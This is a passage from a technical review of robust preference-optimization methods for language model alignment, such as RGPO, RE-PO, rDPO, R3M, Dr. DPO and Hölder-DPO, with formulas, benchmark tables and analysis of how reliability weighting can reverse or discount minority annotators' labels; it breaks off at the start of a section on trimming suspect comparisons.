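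Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and two variants. IPO pulls the margin towards a fixed target, and SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. The baselines used unweighted votes and also left out ties. Language models judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, without and with RGPO.

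| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
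| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 22 of the 24 scores, mostly by one to three points. The largest gains were for SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the models much worse. RGPO reversed part of this decline, but three of those four scores remained below those of the untrained models.

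The evidence is weaker that the gains come from knowing who is reliable. In the DPO experiment with Llama on MultiPref, using the agreement weights without the inferred labels left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 35.8 and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 42.5. Using only the inferred labels gave 37.5 on AlpacaEval and 45.4 on Arena-Hard, which was most of the improvement. When Huang and colleagues used $s$ as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs zero weight, the AlpacaEval score fell back to the DPO baseline. The best AlpacaEval score, 39.1, came with $\lambda = 3$, which keeps all the weights between 0.50 and 0.66.

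Label inference also removes many pairs. It raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer pairs than the baseline. That probably explains why each pass through the data took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues credit to cleaner data and better weighting. A baseline that dropped the same number of pairs by counting votes would show whether estimating reliability adds anything. The nearest comparison removed labels that annotators had marked as unsure and reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval and 45.2 on Arena-Hard, but it removed only 4% of the labels. The HelpSteer2 gains can't come from knowing individual annotators, because RGPO had only list positions for that dataset, not annotator identities.

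### RE-PO: update reliability during training

Cao and colleagues combine the two stages in Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO). It uses the Crowd-BT formula, but the language model being trained supplies the probability $p$ that the annotator's choice is the truly preferred answer. For DPO, $p = \sigma(m)$. The probability that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_u}{p\,\eta_u + (1-p)(1-\eta_u)},$$

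and the loss splits the label between the two answers:

$$-w\log\sigma(m) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The training code keeps a running average of $w$ over each annotator's labels and uses it as that annotator's new reliability. One label per pair is enough because the model's prediction takes the place of a second annotator's label.

Cao and colleagues proved that these updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all 50%. The second assumption is strong, because the model is supposed to learn those preferences from the labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. They started with instruction-tuned models and did not see this failure.

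Their main experiments used preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again judged by a language model. CPO is a DPO variant that also rewards the model directly for making the chosen answer more likely.

| Method | Mistral-7B, without → with RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, without → with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 → 35.5 | 40.8 → 44.1 |
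| IPO | 30.8 → 32.9 | 43.6 → 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 → 27.6 | 35.9 → 40.1 |

The largest gain is 7.0 points, for DPO on Mistral, with a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 10%. (IPO on Llama also gained 7.0 points by the raw win rate, from 41.6 to 48.6.) On Mistral, other starting values gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points, and other update rates gave 1.6 to 4.9. Cao and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmark they used to report the gain, so 7.0 is probably optimistic. Label smoothing, which simply trains towards less than full certainty, beat RE-PO in two of the eight cases in the table.

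The 7-point gain also does not come from differences between annotators. These datasets have no annotator IDs, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. With a single $\eta$, RE-PO can only reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. Sometimes this catches an obvious mistake. One prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 14, but the answer marked as preferred followed the number with a long run of invented exercises. RE-PO gave that label a weight of 0.037.

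Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), however, proved in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can find every flipped label among $n$ comparisons with one annotation each only if margins are of order $\log n$. At a margin of 3, an honest Bradley-Terry annotator prefers the lower-reward response about 470 times in 10,000 comparisons, and these labels look just like flips. The expected number falls to one only at a margin of about 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000.

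RE-PO also has no category for ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that this class of methods does not adequately account for pairs that carry no preference information. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has to choose between two equally good answers, and the model's preference probability is 0.5, RE-PO gives the arbitrary choice a weight of 0.9.

On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each annotator and raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points, so they don't depend on one judge. But Cao and colleagues don't report a MultiPref run with one reliability shared by all annotators, which would show how much of the gain comes from using annotator IDs.

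### How a dissenter's labels get reversed

Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.3 and chooses A on a pair where the model is undecided, so $p = 0.5$. Then

$$w = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.3.$$

The loss puts a weight of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B. Its slope with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - w = 0.2$. Because the slope is positive, training lowers the margin and moves the model towards B, even though the annotator chose A. Ordinary DPO would have a slope of −0.5 and move the model towards A.

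This happens on every pair, whatever the model's current opinion. The formula for $w$ is equivalent to

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = m + \log\frac{\eta_u}{1-\eta_u},$$

so $w$ is below $\sigma(m)$ whenever $\eta_u$ is below 0.5, and the label always pushes the model away from the annotator's choice. Above 0.5 it always pushes towards the choice, though perhaps very weakly. Cao and colleagues describe a very low weight as flipping the direction of training. By this formula, a low weight on a label from an annotator above 0.5 makes training nearly ignore the label, and only annotators below 0.5 have their labels reversed.

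An annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority can quickly end up with an estimated reliability near zero. Suppose an annotator prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones, and the model gives each of their choices a probability of 10%. With full updates, a starting reliability of 0.9 falls to 0.5, then 0.1, then about 0.01. With the running average, the estimate falls more slowly but ends up just as low.

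Careless annotators are much less likely to have an estimated reliability below 0.5. Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so their reliability stays near 0.5 and their labels have almost no effect. An annotator who is wrong on 90% of two-way choices must be judging the answers by a different criterion or have mixed up the buttons. Reliability weighting reverses this annotator's labels, even though they were paying attention.

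Giving each annotator a single reliability also causes problems when an annotator disagrees with the majority on only some pairs. Suppose an annotator disagrees on 60% of pairs, and the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 90% on every pair. The best-fitting $\eta_u$ is 0.375, which is below 0.5, so training reverses all of this annotator's labels, including those that agree with the majority. If the annotator disagrees on 40% of pairs instead, $\eta_u$ is 0.625. The dissenting labels then move the model toward the annotator's stated preference, but their gradient is only 6% as large as it would be in DPO.

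Keeping every $\eta_u$ at or above 0.5 would stop RE-PO from reversing any annotator's labels, but it would also prevent it from correcting the labels of annotators who really did swap the buttons. Even without this floor, researchers can easily count the annotators whose final $\eta_u$ is below 0.5 and read some of their labels.

RGPO's inference step can also reverse labels. Suppose there are no ties, two annotators with 70% accuracy split between A and B, and a third with 20% accuracy chooses B. B has the majority, but the first two votes cancel out, and the third favors A by 4 to 1 because that annotator is wrong four times out of five. If A and B are otherwise equally common, the inferred label is A, with a probability of 80%.

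### Can the latent label be just a summary?

The reversals follow from the assumption that each pair has one correct preference and that annotators differ only in how well they report it. Liu and colleagues likewise describe reliability as how closely an annotator's choices follow the hidden reward ordering. A model that assumes a single ordering must treat an annotator who consistently follows a different one as consistently wrong. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the Dawid-Skene approach "a popularity contest for labels" because it measures reliability by agreement with other annotators.

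A second assumption makes this worse. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model is that annotators' responses are independent given the true label. This may be reasonable for doctors who each occasionally mishear a patient. But annotators who prefer short answers disagree with the majority on the same pairs, and the model cannot represent their shared preference.

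Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection. They describe the latent preference as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting annotations into a coherent signal, and say it isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. One can test this by considering what the estimator would return for a population that really is divided.

Suppose 70% of annotators choose the longer answer 90% of the time, the other 30% choose the shorter one 90% of the time, and the pairs differ only in length. Four people label each pair. On about 8% of pairs, at least three of the four come from the minority. If three minority annotators choose the short answer and one majority annotator chooses the long one, the Dawid-Skene model infers that the long answer is better, at odds of more than 6,000 to 1. If the aggregated label only has to name what most of the population would choose, this inference is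 correct, and better than counting the four votes, which would favor the short answer.

Crowd-BT fails if the summary also has to reflect how divided people are. Long answers get 66% of the labels, and the pooled fit estimates a reward difference of 0.66. Crowd-BT assigns the minority a reliability of 0.1 or less and estimates a difference of at least 2.2, the same as if everybody belonged to the majority. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives long and short answers equally often, the policy would give long answers at least 90% of the time instead of 66%. Crowd-BT treats each extra minority label for a short answer as evidence for the long answer, whereas a mean or vote count would move towards the short answer.

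Whether this matters depends on how much of the disagreement is error. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined disagreements in a dataset of posts labelled for sexism and classed 76% of them as valid opinions, mostly because several labels were defensible. That share may not carry over to preference pairs, but it conflicts with the assumption that disagreement is noise. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) objects that Bayesian models of annotators still produce a single true label and so hide how much people disagreed.

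The benchmark gains can't settle the question, because each AlpacaEval judge applies one set of tastes to every answer. A method that turns a 70–30 split among annotators into a firm preference could score higher there just because the judge's tastes match the majority's.

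## Losses that limit the pull of a contradicted label

Even without annotator IDs, RE-PO can give less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Several other methods do this directly by changing the loss. They suit the common case where each pair has one label from an unknown annotator. But they use only the margin, so they treat a wrong click and a firm minority view the same way if the model assigns both labels the same probability.

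A label's pull is the size of the loss's slope at that label's margin. For the standard loss, the pull is $\sigma(-m)$, which never exceeds 1. At a margin of −4, where the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 1.8%, it is 0.98. A single label therefore can't distort the fit the way Hampel's misplaced decimal point distorted the mean. Under IPO's squared loss, it can, because the pull grows without limit as the margin falls. The standard loss's pull is bounded, but it never fades, however low a probability the model gives the label.

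The limit of 1 applies only to a label's pull on the margin, and its pull on the reward model's parameters can be larger. Suppose the reward is a weight times the answer's length. At equal margins, a label on two answers that differ by 1,000 words moves the weight 100 times as far as a label on two answers that differ by 10 words. This is also true of the losses below.

### Two ways to use a flip rate

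Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite. With an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

Label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the standard pull. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the pull of a label at a margin of −4 falls only from 0.98 to 0.78, so smoothing does little about outliers. It has more effect on labels that the model already agrees with. Above a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, the pull becomes negative and training lowers the margin.

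Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing is biased, meaning that its average over randomly flipped labels differs from the ordinary loss on the unflipped ones. Their method, rDPO, removes this bias by subtracting the opposite label where smoothing adds it:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

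Now every label pulls harder than before. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the extra pull is 0.33, which brings the total at −4 to 1.32.

rDPO corrects for flipped labels on average, even though it strengthens the pull of each one. Take 100 labels on similar pairs, where the correct label has a margin of 4 and 20 labels are flipped. Under the standard loss, the 80 correct labels push the margin up with a total of 1.4 and the 20 flipped ones push it down with 19.6, so the margin shrinks. Under rDPO, the totals are 28.1 up and 26.3 down, and the difference of 1.8 is exactly what 100 clean labels would have given. Random flips shrink reward differences, and the extra pull restores them, provided that there are enough correct labels to cancel the flipped ones in the expected proportion. An outlier that isn't part of such a mixture just gets a third more pull than under the standard loss.

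The same flip rate can produce the opposite behaviour. One can simply maximize the likelihood of the observed labels under the Crowd-BT formula, with the same reliability of $1-\varepsilon$ for everyone. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the pull is then

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\,(1-p),$$

which is only 0.05 at −4. A label that the model finds very unlikely is probably a flip, so this loss nearly ignores it. (Label smoothing is an upper bound on this loss, but the bound loses the fading.) Chowdhury and colleagues reject this version too because its average over flips isn't the clean loss. Yet with many labels on one pair, both versions recover the same reward difference. They differ in how they treat labels that random flipping doesn't explain.

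The rDPO theorem assumes random flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, a policy linear in its features apart from normalization, and training data that cover those features well. With $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, the estimation error is of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Matching the precision of clean data takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. In practice the rate is unknown, and Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting it between 0.05 and 0.2.

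### R3M puts a cap on the pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label $i$ its own shift $\delta_i$, which stands for whatever led the annotator astray. Their method, R3M, minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most shifts at zero. The best shift has a simple formula, $\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i,\ 0\}$. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the threshold $\log(1/\lambda-1)$ is 0.85, so a label at −4 gets a shift of 4.85.

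Substituting the shift back into the loss shows that R3M is the logistic loss with a cap on its slope. Above the threshold, the shift is zero and the loss is the standard one. Below it, $m_i + \delta_i$ stays at 0.85 whatever the margin is, so the loss changes only through the penalty $\lambda(0.85 - m_i)$, which is linear with slope $-\lambda$. The pull is therefore $\min\{\sigma(-m), \lambda\}$, which is 0.3 for a label with a margin of −4.

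Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, describe the same construction with a squared loss for comparisons of multimedia quality, under the name Huber-LASSO. They criticize it as slow and always biased. The bias arises because the cap leaves each outlier pulling with $\lambda$, however extreme it is. Their alternative limits the number of shifts instead of their size, which amounts to removing the worst-fitting comparisons.

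A positive shift is also weak evidence that a label is wrong. With $\lambda = 0.3$, every label that the model considers less than 70% likely gets a positive shift, including many that the model agrees with.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of outliers $s$ grows more slowly than the number of labels $n$ and the true shifts stay below a fixed size. Their bound on the squared error contains the term $16s/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1/4, so the bound is at least 256 times the share of outliers. If 1% of labels are outliers, the bound is at least 2.56 for a dataset of any size, and a squared error of 2.56 corresponds to an error of 1.6 in a typical reward difference.

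The theorem gives no reason to prefer a cap below 1, so the case for one rests on the experiments. The theorem sets the penalty to $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ labels, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formulas above. At that value the cap is 1, every best shift is zero, and R3M is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The result therefore shows that ordinary training with bounded rewards is also robust to a vanishing share of limited outliers.

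### Losses whose pull fades

A redescending loss limits pull more than a cap does, because the pull returns to zero as a data point becomes more extreme. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on estimating dose-response curves, names Tukey's biweight and the Welsch loss as standard choices for numerical data. The flip-rate likelihood above is also redescending. Three methods for preference data reduce the pull of strongly contradicted labels in a similar way, and with their usual settings they are closely related.

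*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes Dr. DPO, whose loss is $-\beta'\log$ of the average of $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ over the dataset. Its pull is the standard pull multiplied by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ and divided by that average. A small $\beta'$ sharply reduces the pull of labels with low predicted probability, while a very large $\beta'$ recovers DPO. With the default $\beta' = 1$ and an average predicted probability of 0.7, the pull at $m = -4$ is about 0.03.

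Among reweightings of the data near the original, the formula favours those that make the labels look most likely. This is closer to a best case, although the name stands for "distributionally robustifying" and Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same framework in the opposite direction, to guard against a future population whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Worst-case training of that kind gives badly fitted labels more weight.

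A symmetric loss is one for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ equals a constant $K$. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use such losses because they don't require anyone to know the flip rate. With random flips the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,(K - \ell(m)) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

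As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this has its minimum in the same place as $\ell(m)$. One example is the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$, whose pull $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ is 0.018 at a margin of −4. Symmetry alone doesn't make the pull fade, since the "unhinged" loss, a straight line, is symmetric and pulls equally at every margin.

The theorem of Nishimori and colleagues lets the flip rate depend only on whether the first or the second answer is truly better, and requires both rates to be below one half. It guarantees that the fitted reward ranks answers correctly, which is enough for the policy to improve on the reference model, but not that the reward differences have the right size. The theorem doesn't cover one of their motivating examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to an older model's. This annotator is wrong whenever the older model's answer is better, so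 the flip rate in those cases is 100%.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO. Ordinary DPO minimizes the KL divergence between the data and the model's predictions, while Hölder-DPO uses a divergence that is less sensitive to contamination. A parameter $\gamma$, 2 by default, controls how quickly a label loses influence as the model gives it lower probability. In the influence calculation, a flipped label has weight $\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.0003 at $m = -4$ and $\gamma = 2$.

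The redescending property holds if the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded. Recovering the clean preferences requires a further assumption, which Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination. Near the true model, the average of $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ over the flipped labels must be close to zero, so the true model must assign the flipped labels very low probability.

They also claim that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, including Dr. DPO. Their proof for Dr. DPO divides a flipped label's weight by the average over flipped labels only. The published loss divides by the average over the whole dataset, which stays well above zero as long as most labels fit, so the flipped label's pull does fade.

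The table collects the pulls, writing $p$ for $\sigma(m)$. A negative pull lowers the margin.

| Loss | Pull | $m=4$ | $m=0$ | $m=-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1-p$ | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| R3M, $\lambda=0.3$ | $\min\{1-p,\lambda\}$ | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
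| Flip-rate likelihood, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | formula above | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$, average $p$ of 0.7 | $p(1-p)/0.7$ | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid loss | $p(1-p)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | $p^2(1-p)$ | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant only changes the speed of training, so for the last three rows the ratios matter more than the values. The strongest pulls are near a margin of zero, where DPO training starts because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. All labels pull equally at that point, so the first steps move the policy toward whichever label is more common on pairs of a given kind. The pull of the less common label then weakens.

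### What becomes of a divided vote

The losses also give different results for ordinary splits without extreme labels. The next table gives the reward difference each loss fits to a single pair with many labels, at the same settings as before.

| Loss | 51–49 | 70–30 | 98–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.04 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Label smoothing | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| rDPO or flip-rate likelihood | 0.07 | 1.6 | no limit |
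| R3M | 0.90 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Sigmoid loss, Dr. DPO, Hölder-DPO as coded | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With R3M, a 51–49 split of labels produces a reward difference of 0.90, which is larger than the standard loss produces for a 70–30 split. When the difference is between −0.85 and 0.85, every label on either side pulls with the same capped strength, so even the slightest majority moves the difference to the edge of that range.

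The bottom row follows from symmetry. A symmetric loss pulls equally at $m$ and $-m$, so a label for A and a label for B always pull with the same strength in opposite directions, and the larger camp wins at every distance. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ maximizes the average of $\sigma(m)$, which has the same solution as the sigmoid loss. And the code that Fujisawa and colleagues print for Hölder-DPO minimizes $-3p^2 + 2p^3$ when $\gamma = 2$. This is a symmetric loss too, because its values at $p$ and $1-p$ always add up to −1. (Its pull at −4 is 0.002, slightly more than the theoretical weight in the first table, on a larger overall scale.)

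This is a side effect of an approximation. For a single pair, the exact divergence sums over both possible labels, and minimizing it would return 0.85 for a 70–30 split, as the standard loss does. The code instead averages over the observed labels. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarse approximation among their limitations but do not mention this consequence.

In real training, early stopping and the similarity between pairs keep the differences finite, but training still tends to turn majorities into certainties. A small $\beta$ would amplify this tendency further in the policy.

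### Flip rates that depend on the pair

A fixed flip rate is implausible because some pairs are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flip-rate likelihood but lets $\varepsilon$ vary between pairs. Its method, FA-DPO, uses logistic regression to predict each pair's flip probability from the answers' lengths, their predictability under the language model, and their current rewards. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between the regression and the policy.

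If the predicted flip probability exceeds one half, the label's pull reverses, much as it does for annotators with low estimated reliability. FA-DPO can therefore learn from labels that are mostly wrong if it correctly identifies where such labels occur.

Two theorems support the method, but each assumes the result of the other. One shows that training on the flipped data has the same solution as training on clean data if the flip probabilities are correct. The other shows that the flip probabilities converge to the right values if the policy already predicts the clean preferences. When both are unknown, the data may not be enough to determine them. For example, a 70–30 split fits a clean preference of 70% with no flips as well as it fits a clean preference of 83% with a flip rate of 20%. These two cases can be distinguished only by assuming that flips follow the chosen features.

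### Tests with flipped labels

Most experiments randomly reverse some of the labels in a preference dataset, train a model on the result and measure how well it predicts the original labels. Wu and colleagues did this on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked as the annotators did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer. All figures are percentages.

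| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Label smoothing | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO came first in every column. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell by seven points, but its win rate rose by five. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the answers, so the win rates are probably too noisy to rank the methods.

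The accuracies don't follow the order of the pulls at −4 either. rDPO has the strongest pull and beat both DPO and label smoothing. IPO, whose pull has no limit, reached 61.5% with 30% flips, against 58.5% for DPO. rDPO was built for random flips, which fall on obvious and doubtful pairs alike, so this test provides little evidence about outliers. Such tests remain common, and *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens, includes one that flips 40% of labels regardless of their content.

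Hölder-DPO did best in the tests by Fujisawa and colleagues, which also used random flips. On OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate was 63% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 65% with a 12-billion-parameter model. Dr. DPO reached 61% and 62%, DPO 58% and 60%, and rDPO slightly less than DPO. Nishimori and colleagues report that symmetric losses were also robust to noise, on an artificial task made from digit images and in language model training.

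Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the content by giving a random logistic model the same kinds of features as FA-DPO and reversing every label for which the model's output exceeded 0.8. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, FA-DPO with Pythia-1B reached 70.8% accuracy. The next best method reached 54.1%, and rDPO reached 47.7%, below DPO's 51.9%. This setup reverses every label in whole groups of similar pairs, which favours a method that can reverse them back. Xu and colleagues deliberately restricted FA-DPO to the length features, but its flip model still had the same form as the one that made the errors. Without added flips, FA-DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO.

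Bukharin and colleagues came closest to testing true outliers. They trained simulated robots on comparisons of short clips, and their "irrational" annotators reversed the labels with the largest true reward differences. In the hardest setting, which works out to a quarter of the labels being reversed, standard training reached 9%, 21% and 8% of the reward attainable with the true reward function on the three robots. R3M reached 21%, 26% and 16%, so both methods essentially failed. R3M helped more with ordinary noise. With very noisy Bradley-Terry annotators, for example, it improved the four-legged "Ant" robot's result from 53% to 66%.

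When Llama-2 7B was trained on unaltered data, R3M raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on a summarization dataset, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Each task had 800 test prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points and the gains are suggestive at best.

A network can still eventually memorize wrong labels when the loss limits their pull. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes this in ordinary classification, where several well-known robust losses gain accuracy quickly and then level off or get worse as the network starts to fit the noise. With one label per preference pair, a pull capped at 0.3 can still raise a wrong label's margin step by step if nothing opposes it.

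### How much noise is in HH-RLHF

Hölder-DPO also estimates the contamination rate. It estimated about 25% for HH-RLHF without added flips, using the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. On the same dataset, R3M assigned a positive shift to 1.2% of the labels, and Cleanlab flagged 39%, though on single answers instead of pairs.

These numbers depend heavily on the settings. R3M counts the labels below a margin that $\lambda$ determines, so a different $\lambda$ would give a different share. Hölder-DPO's estimate depends on $\gamma$. In a test on film reviews with a true flip rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% at $\gamma = 2$, 41% at $\gamma = 6$ and 44% at $\gamma = 8$. Fujisawa and colleagues found that the estimate at the default setting was accurate up to a flip rate of 20% in that test and then levelled off, though it was nearly perfect on a cleaned-up version of HH-RLHF.

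The formula has a deeper problem. With $p_i$ for the probability that the trained model gives to label $i$, the estimate at $\gamma = 2$ is

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \bar p\;\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^3},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. It is zero only if all the probabilities are equal. Suppose half the pairs are obvious, with the right label and $p_i = 1$, and the other half are toss-ups with $p_i = 0.5$. No label is wrong, but the estimate is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.625/0.5625$, or 17%. The formula counts doubt as contamination.

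This explains why the estimate can work well on the cleaned-up version and still mislead on the original. In the cleaned-up version, GPT-4 wrote the better answers, and models trained on it predict about 99% of the labels, so an added flip is easy to detect. On the original, the best method in Wu and colleagues' experiment agreed with only 66% of held-out labels, so a good part of the 25% may be close calls.

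Fujisawa and colleagues examined the labels that the method would remove. These often involved a prompt that a chatbot should refuse, such as a harmful request, and two answers that both provided the information. They consider the rankings of such pairs inconsistent. Removing the flagged labels raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method they tried, and plain DPO trained on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. This suggests that training on the flagged labels made answers worse by GPT-4's standards, but it doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Annotators who had to choose the less harmful of two bad answers may have disagreed about what makes one worse.

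### Whether close calls and value disputes fit the assumptions

Label noise on close calls doesn't need a robust loss, because the standard loss averages it out. In simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the reward model improved with more data in nearly the same way whether or not the labels had Bradley-Terry noise, although with the noise it took more comparisons for the pattern to become clear.

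Close calls don't meet most of the theorems' conditions for contamination. R3M's theorem requires the contaminated share of the data to shrink as the dataset grows, and the share of close calls doesn't. Hölder-DPO requires contaminated labels to be in the tail, where the square of their probability is "close to zero". But if the true reward difference is 0.5, a label for the worse answer has a probability of 38%, and the square of this is 0.14. Symmetric losses still favour the better answer, but they lose the information that the difference was small.

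In value disputes, whether Hölder-DPO's guarantee applies depends on the size of the minority. The smaller and firmer a minority is, the better it fits the definition of contamination. Suppose 30% of annotators firmly prefer B. Their labels have a probability of 30% under an accurate pooled model, so they violate the tail assumption and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the minority is 2%, the square of the probability is 0.0004 and the assumption holds almost perfectly. Under the guarantee, the method then recovers the preferences of the other 98% as if the minority had never answered.

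Random flips describe value disputes poorly, since people disagree about some topics much more than others. Flip models that depend on the pair describe these disputes better, which also makes them riskier. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and FA-DPO also uses it to predict flips. Its length features are the pair's average length and the size of the gap between the two answers. From these, the regression can learn that annotators often contradict the policy when the gap is large, and so treat labels on such pairs as unreliable, though it can't learn that short answers are worse. If a third of annotators prefer short answers, FA-DPO could discount their labels on the pairs where they express that preference.

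Fujisawa and colleagues state that their definition of robustness treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but inappropriate for helping people form opinions or deliberate. A general-purpose chatbot does all of these and is often trained with one reward model, so its developers would have to choose which loss to apply to each prompt.

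## Removing suspect comparisons before or during training

Trimming removes a strongly contradicted label from the dataset, while a redescending loss keeps it but gives it almost no influence. Trimming requires choosing how to rank the comparisons and what share to drop, and a bad choice of either can produce a worse model than not trimming.

### Fit, rank, drop, refit

Minimizing the trimmed loss means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ and the set $S$ of comparisons to keep at the same time. For $N$ comparisons and a trimming share $\tau$, the problem is

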